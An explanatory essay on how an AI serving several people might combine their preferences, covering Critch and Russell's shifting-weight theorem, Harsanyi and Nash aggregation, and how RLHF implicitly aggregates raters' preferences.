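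No fixed weights produce this policy. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, splitting it scores 20, and giving Bob the whole cake scores 30(1 − r). The robot therefore gives Alice the whole cake if r is above 2/3, gives it to Bob if r is below 1/3, and splits it in between, whatever the colour. At exactly 2/3, it could use the colour to choose between splitting the cake and giving it all to Alice, but Bob would never get more than half. Likewise, Alice would never get more than half at exactly 1/3. So at least one of them always expects 20 or less.

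Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal policy has to maximise, at every step,

w₁ × P₁(observations) × E₁(U₁) + w₂ × P₂(observations) × E₂(U₂).

Here w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, which the principals must settle by some other means. P₁(observations) is the probability the first principal assigned in advance to what the AI has since observed, given the actions it took. E₁(U₁) is the first principal's expected utility from the next action, calculated from that principal's own beliefs. The AI multiplies each principal's starting weight by the probability that principal assigned to what the AI observed.

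With equal starting weights, a red cake changes Alice's share of the total weight from 50% to 90%:

| After a red cake | Score with equal fixed weights | Score with shifted weights |
|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | 15 | 27 |
| Split | 20 | 20 |
| All to Bob | 15 | 3 |

The bet is worth making only if Alice and Bob each give their own colour a probability above 2/3. If that probability is p, the bet is worth 30p to each of them, compared with 20 for splitting the cake. At 60% confidence the bet is worth 18, so the robot splits the cake whatever its colour.

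The AI can randomise between policies at the start, so the pairs of expected utilities it can offer form a convex set. Every Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximises w₁E₁(U₁) + w₂E₂(U₂) for some starting weights. The proof then uses an imaginary coin that lands heads with probability w₁. On heads, the world works as Alice believes and only her utility counts. On tails, the same is true of Bob. An AI that maximised expected utility in this set-up would maximise the same sum. It would also use each observation to update its probability that the coin had landed heads, and those updated probabilities are the shifting weights. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, as in Harsanyi's case, observations carry no information about the coin, so the weights never move.

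Critch (2017) notes in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that the AI behaves as if it were discovering whose values are correct, but he calls the coin a fiction. Seeing the cake's colour gives the AI evidence about cakes but not about who deserves to eat them.

The AI avoids Mongin's impossibility because the value it puts on an outcome depends on what it has seen. If it has seen a red cake, it gives Alice's utility nine times as much weight as Bob's, and if it has seen a green one, it gives Bob's nine times as much weight as Alice's. Mongin excluded such preferences by requiring that the group's utility for an outcome be the same in every state of the world.

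Critch and Russell call a policy Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another. Under this definition, the theorem can fail when a principal's starting weight is zero. For example, if Bob's weight is zero and Alice is allergic to cake, the formula lets the robot throw the cake away, which hurts Bob and helps nobody. The 2018 version of the theorem holds for zero weights too, because it uses a weaker definition under which a policy isn't Pareto-optimal only if some other policy is strictly better for both principals.

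### The grid-world experiment

Critch and Russell worked on that version with Nishant Desai, also at Berkeley. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, the three put a simulated agent on a grid with two goals. Principal 1 wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed every move would succeed. Principal 2 wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed the ground was icy, so that one move in five would send the agent to the wrong neighbouring square.

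In the first run, every move succeeded. The agent set off towards goal 2. Principal 1 had given each success a probability of 1 and Principal 2 had given it 0.8, so each success raised Principal 1's relative weight by a quarter. After eight successes that weight had grown about sixfold, and at frame 9 the agent turned towards goal 1. In the second run, the ground was icy and the first move failed. Principal 1 had considered this impossible, so Principal 1's weight dropped permanently to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

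Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the losing principal would have expected as each run unfolded. From each point on the agent's path, they ran 100 simulations of the world as that principal believed it to be. Principal 2's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned at frame 9, then fell sharply. Principal 1 stopped expecting a high reward at the first slip.

In the experiment, the rule worked as the theorem predicts, but simulated principals cannot object to losing. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that real principals might be tempted to stop cooperating. One NeurIPS 2018 reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, since they often prefer a fair arrangement to an efficient one that favours somebody else.

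### Sharing an AI instead of racing

The risk of withdrawal is serious because Critch wanted to make sharing an AI more attractive than racing to build one. If two nations cannot agree on what a joint system should do, each may build its own, and the race would leave both with less time to make their systems safe. MIRI's announcement of the result, *New paper* (2017), adds that two groups' aligned superintelligences would differ far less from each other than either would from a misaligned one. On that view, both sides have a strong reason to share, and they are more likely to accept a policy worth 27 to each than one worth 20.

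But the nation that loses the early bets will lose weight in the AI's decisions while it still has its own army and engineers. Critch and Russell say their approach could help negotiations succeed, provided the principals still uphold the contract after its bets have been settled. They leave open how to ensure this. Pareto optimality does not even guarantee that both sides will sign. Critch points out that a policy that serves Alice and disregards Bob is Pareto-optimal, though Bob would do better to buy his own robot than to accept it.

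In a series of posts begun in 2022 on the discussion site LessWrong, Critch later argued that utility theory lacks a basic concept, the boundaries between agents, such as a cell's membrane, a garden fence or a national border. His own formula leaves them out too. It compares policies only by the expected utilities they produce, so it makes no difference whether Alice and Bob bought the cake together or Alice baked it in her own kitchen.

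### Power for good forecasters

The weights can shift very fast. If Alice and Bob disagree in the same way about the colors of three cakes, which both treat as independent, and all three turn out red, Alice's weight relative to Bob's grows by a factor of 9 × 9 × 9 = 729. MIRI lists the large advantage this gives to whoever best predicts the AI's inputs as an open problem. A company that shared an AI with a town would probably have better data and forecasters than the town. Under this rule, it would gradually gain control over matters where its forecasting skill gives it no special claim, such as where to put the park.

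The cake example shows that principals can gain by lying about their beliefs, although one of the NeurIPS referees thought an advantage of this approach was that they would want to report them accurately. Suppose Alice is still 90% sure of red but tells the robot that she is only 50% sure. If the cake is red, her weight is 0.5 to Bob's 0.1, and she still gets all of it. If it is green, her weight is 0.5 to Bob's 0.9. Splitting the cake then scores 28 and giving it all to Bob scores 27, so she gets half. By her real beliefs, she expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 from lying, compared with 27 from being honest. Bob now expects only 18, less than he would get from a simple split.

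Critch lists honest reporting as an unsolved problem, and a general solution may have drawbacks. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024) cites Bahel and Sprumont's result that a rule must be a "state-by-state dictatorship" if it respects unanimity and gives nobody a reason to lie about their beliefs or tastes. Under such a rule, one person gets their way in each state of the world, so the robot could never split the cake.

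Even if both are honest, the bet is a case of spurious unanimity. Alice and Bob together expect 54 units from it, but the robot will hand out a whole cake worth 30. Splitting the cake would have given them 40 in total. No single probability of red makes the bet better than the split for both of them, since each would have to win more than two-thirds of the time. An outsider who knows nothing about the cake can tell that at least one of them is making a mistake.

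This does not mean the robot should refuse. Adults may bet with their own cake, and a friend who holds the stakes does nothing wrong by handing them to the winner. Mongin himself distinguishes the Pareto condition, which concerns people's preferences, from the democratic principle that their decisions are binding. Two nations that negotiate a contract they understand have made such a decision. But if a city's AI has only estimated the residents' beliefs and preferences, the residents have not decided anything, and Mongin's objection still applies in full.

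### Restricting the Pareto condition and merging beliefs

In 2004, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed a repair that applies the Pareto condition only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the events that matter to the choice. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and the group's probabilities must be a weighted average of its members' probabilities.

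Their example is a duel, and Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, adds numbers to it. Two gentlemen are each 85% sure of winning. The first values winning at 1 and losing at −5, the second values winning at 1 and losing at 0, and both value not fighting at 0. The first therefore expects 0.1 from the duel and the second expects 0.85, so both want to fight. But when their utilities and probabilities are averaged, the duel has an expected value of −0.75, so the group prefers not to fight.

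Dietrich then supposes that everyone learns that the second man does not have the better weapon, as he had thought likely. The group's verdict now depends on the order in which it does the sums:

| After the news | Chance that the first man wins | Group's score for the duel |
|---|---|---|
| Each man updates, then the group averages | 72% | −0.19 |
| The group averages, then updates | 83% | 0.08 |

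A group that averages probabilities may therefore make a plan and then reverse it after receiving news it had already allowed for. Dietrich proves that, under a very weak Pareto condition and a continuity requirement, only geometric averaging avoids this. The group raises each member's probability to a power that reflects that member's influence, multiplies these together, and rescales the results to add up to one. In the duel this gives 80% and a score of 0.01 in either order. However, anyone with influence over the group's beliefs can veto a possibility by giving it a probability of zero, as Principal 1 in the grid world would have done to the icy ground.

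Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, object to settling the group's beliefs and its values with the same theorem, because beliefs should depend on evidence, while how to weigh people is an ethical question. In the urn example, both people put the chance of an even number at 10% before they talk, so any average of their views is also 10%, even though their combined information makes an even number certain.

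Pivato and Tchouante apply the Pareto condition only to bets whose probabilities people nearly agree on, even when their other beliefs are very different. Two people may disagree about tomorrow's rainfall, but both will think a distant decimal digit of the measurement is about equally likely to be even or odd. These bets are enough to derive the weighted sum of utilities without restricting the group's beliefs. This suits an AI that knows more than its principals, because the AI can weigh their interests by Harsanyi's formula and form its beliefs from the best evidence available.

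Recent work has found spurious unanimity even among people with identical beliefs, if those beliefs are vague. In an example from *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025), two politicians agree only that the chance of a certain event lies between 20% and 80%. A reform would give one of them 30 and the other −70 if the event happens, and the reverse if it does not. The status quo is worth 0 to both, but neither is willing to say that it is at least as good as the reform. If the group had to respect that shared reluctance, it could not say so either, although the reform totals −40 whatever happens. Kurata and Nakamura would respect such reluctance only where people's tastes agree. The group's beliefs must then be vague too, and must include at least one average of every combination of its members' plausible beliefs.

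All these repairs leave Critch's principals worse off by their own beliefs. If the robot merges Alice's and Bob's beliefs, by either kind of average, it puts the chance of red at 50% and splits the cake. Each of them gets 20 and believes that the robot with shifting weights would have been worth 27. A government that provides an AI for its citizens can accept that complaint, since it has good reason to think that one of the two who disagree is wrong. But if a company is trying to persuade two rival states to share an AI, both may refuse to sign.

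## Should an AI maximise a weighted sum?

In 2013, four years before Critch published his theorem, Alex Mennen used Harsanyi's to argue that an AI serving humanity has no acceptable alternative to maximising a weighted sum of people's utilities. His LessWrong post, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, is about coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had reflected more. Mennen argues that any other rule can lead the AI to choose an option that everyone thinks is worse than an available alternative. This is his reply to the many people who dislike adding up everyone's utilities, often because someone who gained enormously from every resource could end up with nearly all of them.

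### Mennen's premises

He assumes that:

1. every person, and the AI, satisfies the VNM axioms;
2. whenever everyone prefers A to B, the AI does too;
3. there is at least one pair of options, C and D, such that everyone prefers C to D.

Without the assumption about C and D, which seems trivial, the AI could have strong preferences of its own about things that leave everyone else indifferent. Suppose nobody cares whether A or B happens, but the AI prefers B. It has to choose between two gambles. The first gives A, with a tiny chance of C instead, and the second gives B, with the same tiny chance of D instead. Everyone prefers the first gamble because they prefer C to D, but if the chance is small enough, the AI still takes the second. So whenever everyone is indifferent between two options, the AI has to be indifferent too, which is the condition Harsanyi used in his own proof.

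Mennen defends the unanimity premise by saying that it would be a little ridiculous for a group to reject what all its members prefer. People with different beliefs can agree for incompatible reasons, but a comment under Mennen's post suggests applying the premise to what they would want if they knew the probabilities as well as the AI did. This fits CEV, which is already meant to correct for ignorance. Mennen defends the VNM axioms only by saying that they are widely agreed to be necessary for rationality.

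After a reader objected, he conceded that the population and its preferences must be fixed. If the AI served whoever was alive at the time, people could gain influence by having children who shared their values, or by killing people who did not. One suggestion in the comments was to count only people alive on a date that has already passed, which removes the incentive but leaves out everyone born later.

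The argument rules out less than it seems to. Mennen agreed with another reader that an AI that simply obeys one person meets all three premises, with a weight of zero for everyone else. The theorem also shows only that other rules can lead to a bad choice, not how often an AI would face one.

A comment under the post gives an argument that does not assume the AI satisfies the VNM axioms. Two people would get utilities of 0 and 4 from option P, 1 each from Q, and 4 and 0 from R. The AI must choose either between P and Q or between Q and R, with equal probability. If it protects whoever is worst off, it picks Q in both cases, and each person's expected utility is 1. If it maximises the sum, it picks P in one case and R in the other, and each person's expected utility is 2. Both people would therefore prefer an AI that maximises the sum before they knew which case would arise.

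### When a coin flip seems fairer

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the independence axiom as a rule for social choice. Suppose Ann and Ben need the same kidney equally badly. The equally weighted sum of their expected utilities is the same whether Ann gets the kidney or a coin flip decides who does, yet the coin flip seems fairer because it gives Ben a chance. If Ann would benefit even slightly more, maximising the sum would mean giving her the kidney without a coin flip.

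Harsanyi replied in 1975 that welfare economists are not exempt from the rules of rational choice. He thought people who decide on behalf of others should meet a higher standard of rationality than in their private affairs. This defends the axiom but doesn't explain why the coin seems fairer. A better reply is that the coin seems fairer because it prevents favouritism and because people resent being passed over without a chance. These effects are part of the outcome, so a weighted sum can count them. "Ann gets the kidney after a fair draw" may be better for Ben than "Ann gets it because the AI picked her". But this doesn't answer someone who thinks the draw is fairer even if Ben never finds out how the AI decided.

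An AI that values fair chances also faces a problem after the coin lands. Suppose the AI prefers flipping the coin to handing Ann the kidney, and the coin comes up for Ann. The AI can now hand her the kidney or flip again, which is the same choice it started with. To avoid flipping forever, it has to take into account that Ben has already had his chance, so its preferences must depend on what could have happened as well as on what still can.

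### Paperclips and staples

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes on LessWrong, raised a similar problem about bargaining. One agent gets 1 unit of utility if 90% of the universe becomes paperclips, and nothing otherwise. Another values staples in the same way. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning, so both would rather build a joint AI that flips a coin to choose between the two goals. But an AI that maximises a weighted sum can never strictly prefer the coin flip to both certain outcomes. If the weights differ, it pursues only one goal, and the other agent would have done better to fight.

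Some readers saw no reason to guarantee that nobody loses out. Freeing a captive makes her kidnapper worse off, but that is no reason to keep her captive. Dai answered that an AI project also needs the cooperation of people who could shut it down. Another commenter thought these people might accept the risk of losing as long as nobody could predict who would lose. Dai replied that the losers would have to be unpredictable even to someone who knew every detail of the design, since otherwise people would have a reason to study it and sabotage it.

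The discussion also produced a way round the problem, which one commenter credited to Yudkowsky. The two agents agree on the odds, flip a coin, and only then build an AI that maximises either paperclips or staples. Each expects a 50% chance of success, and the finished AI satisfies the VNM axioms. Dai accepted that this works but found it unsatisfying, because the agents have to choose the compromise themselves and the AI does not embody their joint preferences. That hardly matters for two negotiators with a contract, but it matters more for CEV, where billions of people have not agreed on any odds and the AI would have to find the compromise for them.

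### Maximising a product

The main rival to the weighted sum can find a compromise without being told the odds. In 1950 John Nash proposed that two bargainers maximise

(U₁ − d₁) × (U₂ − d₂),

where d₁ and d₂ are the utilities they would get without a deal. If the joint AI makes paperclips with probability p, the product is (p − 0.3) × (0.7 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. The alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant developed the idea in a series of LessWrong posts begun in 2022, under the name "geometric rationality". In his version, each person's gain is raised to the power of that person's weight before the gains are multiplied.

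Suppose an AI has $100 to divide between Alice and Bob, who would otherwise get nothing and whose utilities are proportional to the money they receive:

| Weights (Alice, Bob) | Weighted sum | Weighted product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | Indifferent between all splits | $50 each |
| 0.7, 0.3 | $100 to Alice | $70 to Alice, $30 to Bob |

A defender of the sum can say that the money example is unusual, because most people value an extra dollar less as they get richer. If utility is the square root of money, maximising the sum with equal weights also gives each person $50. But this reply doesn't apply to the kidney example. VNM utility is always proportional to the probability of getting an indivisible good, so flipping a coin for the kidney still doesn't increase the sum.

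Maximising the product also avoids comparing units of utility between people. Tripling all of Ben's numbers triples every product, so their order stays the same. However, the result depends on what each person would get without a deal, which favours the more powerful. If the paperclip maker had a 50% chance of winning the war and the staple maker only 10%, maximising the product would mean making paperclips with a probability of 70%.

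Garrabrant accepts that his rule violates independence, and gives the example of a married couple choosing a city. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Some numbers show how the rule works:

| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 1.4 | 8.2 | 11.5 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 1 | 8.8 | 8.8 |

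If they have to choose between Atlanta and Boston, they choose Boston. Now suppose Bob has an 80% chance of a job in California, which is worth 10 to him and 1 to Alice. The couple then plans to move to Atlanta if the job falls through, because Bob has already had a good chance of getting what he wants. Garrabrant argues that if it does fall through, they would refuse to pay a small fee to switch to Boston, because they are keeping to a plan that was fair when they made it. This answers the objection that they would pay for a change of plan they could have foreseen.

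Critics on LessWrong reply that the product is a decision procedure, not a preference. A group may have good reasons to use an odd procedure, such as limited information or a fear that members will lie, but the critics find it confusing to call the results the group's preferences. They may be right about the word "preference", but a designer still has to decide what the AI should do. In the choice between P, Q and R, a product maximiser that takes each case separately picks Q both times, because Q has a product of 1 and the others have a product of 0. Each person then expects 1. If it plans for both cases in advance, it picks P and R, and each person expects 2. So maximising the product avoids results that everyone regrets only if the AI plans ahead for all the choices it may face and keeps to the plan. Maximising a fixed weighted sum leads to the same choices whether or not the AI plans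 ahead.

About three years after Garrabrant's posts, discussion on the site turned to groups that bargain with other groups. If each group maximises a product and the groups then maximise a product of their own, the result generally differs from what their members would reach by bargaining together. Sums are simpler, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum of everyone's utilities.

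Any plan that maximises the product also maximises a weighted sum for some set of weights, though other plans may tie with it. But one has to find the plan before finding those weights. A comment under Mennen's post compares describing the product rule as maximising a weighted sum to saying that every calculation whose answer is a whole number above 1 is really a multiplication of primes.

### What preference training adds up

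Chatbot developers combine people's preferences in another way, often without choosing a rule for doing so. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of responses. A reward model learns to give higher scores to responses raters tend to choose, and developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses. The review *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every such training method is implicitly a collective decision rule.

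*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that the standard method ranks responses by Borda count, given enough data and a reward model that can give any response any score. A response's Borda count is the average probability that a rater would prefer it to the alternatives. Suppose two raters prefer response A by 1 unit of utility and a third prefers B by 5. If they always choose the response they prefer, A wins two-thirds of the comparisons and gets the higher score, but Harsanyi's sum with equal weights favours B by 5 to 2.

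In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention it less, which helps most users a little and harms poorer students a lot.

The Borda count also depends on which other responses are in the data. If three raters rank A above B above C, and two rank B above C above A, then B gets the highest score, although A would beat B if C were removed.

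The problem arises because a comparison records which response a rater prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that training on numerical utilities would recover the average, but those utilities would have to be on a common scale. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) try to recover the average from comparisons alone, and cite Harsanyi to justify that aim. They assume that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. If so, the response chosen more often in a pair also has the higher average utility. Their method therefore trains the reward model to pick the majority's choice in each pair, without trying to match the size of the majority.

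The new method was tested on 200 simulated people, built from real people's answers to about 500 survey questions. A language model estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one response to another, across 43,834 pairs. The method cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. It also reduced the angle between the estimated and true average preferences from 63° to 41°, although the simulated people did not satisfy the symmetry assumption.

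These are useful gains, but the method fails in the cases where Harsanyi's sum differs most clearly from a vote. Aouad and colleagues describe a population in which 70% of people slightly prefer one response and 30% strongly prefer the other. If the preferences have strengths of 1 and 10, Harsanyi's sum favours the second response, but about 51% of choices favour the first, so both the standard method and the sign estimator pick the first. Their measure of strength is also debatable, because it treats people who choose more consistently as caring more. Someone can consistently prefer one font to another without caring much which is used.

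### Voting axioms

Other researchers ask whether training at least respects unanimity. A Borda count does, but real reward models cannot score each response independently, because similar responses tend to get similar scores. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a simple reward model, whose scores are a linear function of a response's features, can score one response above another even when every rater prefers the second. This can happen when the two responses are nearly identical and the model has fitted its scores to larger disagreements elsewhere.

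Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, simulated such a case with six options and two groups of voters. As the number of comparisons grew, the share of runs in which standard training violated a unanimous preference rose to 100%. A repaired rule from Ge and colleagues never violated one. It ranks options by how many others they beat in a majority vote, so it would still choose A over B for the three raters above.

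In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters. They prove that unanimity can still fail with more flexible reward models, including small neural networks of any fixed width. For linear models, they restore unanimity by using comparisons of equal length, spread evenly over all directions in feature space. Majority preferences can still lose, but they doubt this is a fault, because with two opposed principles, strict majority rule would switch entirely from one to the other as the second's share of the votes passed 50%.

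Their result is another form of Harsanyi's theorem. If all the voters favour at least one change, a linear reward that favours every such change must be a weighted sum of the voters' own linear rewards, with no negative weights. But comparisons do not show how strongly each voter cares, so the weights need not be the ones a utilitarian would choose.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) provide more support for maximising the sum in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. Also assuming linear utilities, they show that pooled training affects each person's expected welfare as if the AI answered every question by following a randomly chosen rater. This resembles Diamond's coin, and it can cause a large loss of welfare when a few people have strong preferences and everyone else mildly disagrees.

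They then add a floor below which nobody's welfare may fall. The best policy under this constraint still maximises a weighted sum, with extra weight for people who would otherwise fall below the floor. Using the preferences of 2,387 people who had rated chatbot responses, they found that the plain sum, pooled training and random choice of a rater each left some people worse off than an AI that answered at random. Floors prevented this but reduced average welfare. A designer can therefore protect people while still maximising a weighted sum, but the extra weights depend on the questions she expects the AI to face, so she has to recalculate them if those questions change.

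### Negotiated norms

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think the search for a better way of combining preferences rests on mistaken assumptions. Many people have no settled way of trading off, say, friendship against career, so their preferences are incomplete and no single utility function represents them. Elicited preferences may also be a poor guide to welfare or to what is morally acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reject the goal of aligning one powerful AI with the preferences of humanity as a whole. Whoever set the weights for such an AI would have great power. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge this about their own method, and add that pooled training already sets weights through the choice of raters.

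As an alternative, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose many AI systems, each of which follows norms suited to its role. The people affected would negotiate those norms. A general-purpose assistant, for example, should meet the standards of a good assistant rather than do whatever its user prefers.

A defender of the sum can accept much of this. If elicited preferences are a poor guide to welfare, that is a reason to use better utilities in the sum. Incomplete preferences are a harder problem because they undermine a premise of the theorem. An AI that has to act will still choose between friendship and career on someone's behalf, but its choice does not show that the person already had an exchange rate between them. The defender can say only that using a consistent rate helps the AI avoid combinations of choices that leave everyone worse off, as always picking Q did.

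A weighted sum can also be used to choose the norms themselves. Harsanyi was a rule utilitarian. He thought people should follow the moral rules that would produce the most total utility if everyone followed them. On this view, the people who write an assistant's norms can ask which norms would do the most good overall, and the assistant need not add up anyone's utilities while it works. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead want norms to be chosen by agreement, which gives people a say that no calculation can replace. But people who can more easily walk away from a negotiation tend to get better terms, just as the stronger paperclip maker got 70%. The others can use the weighted sum to argue against those terms, provided they can defend the weights.
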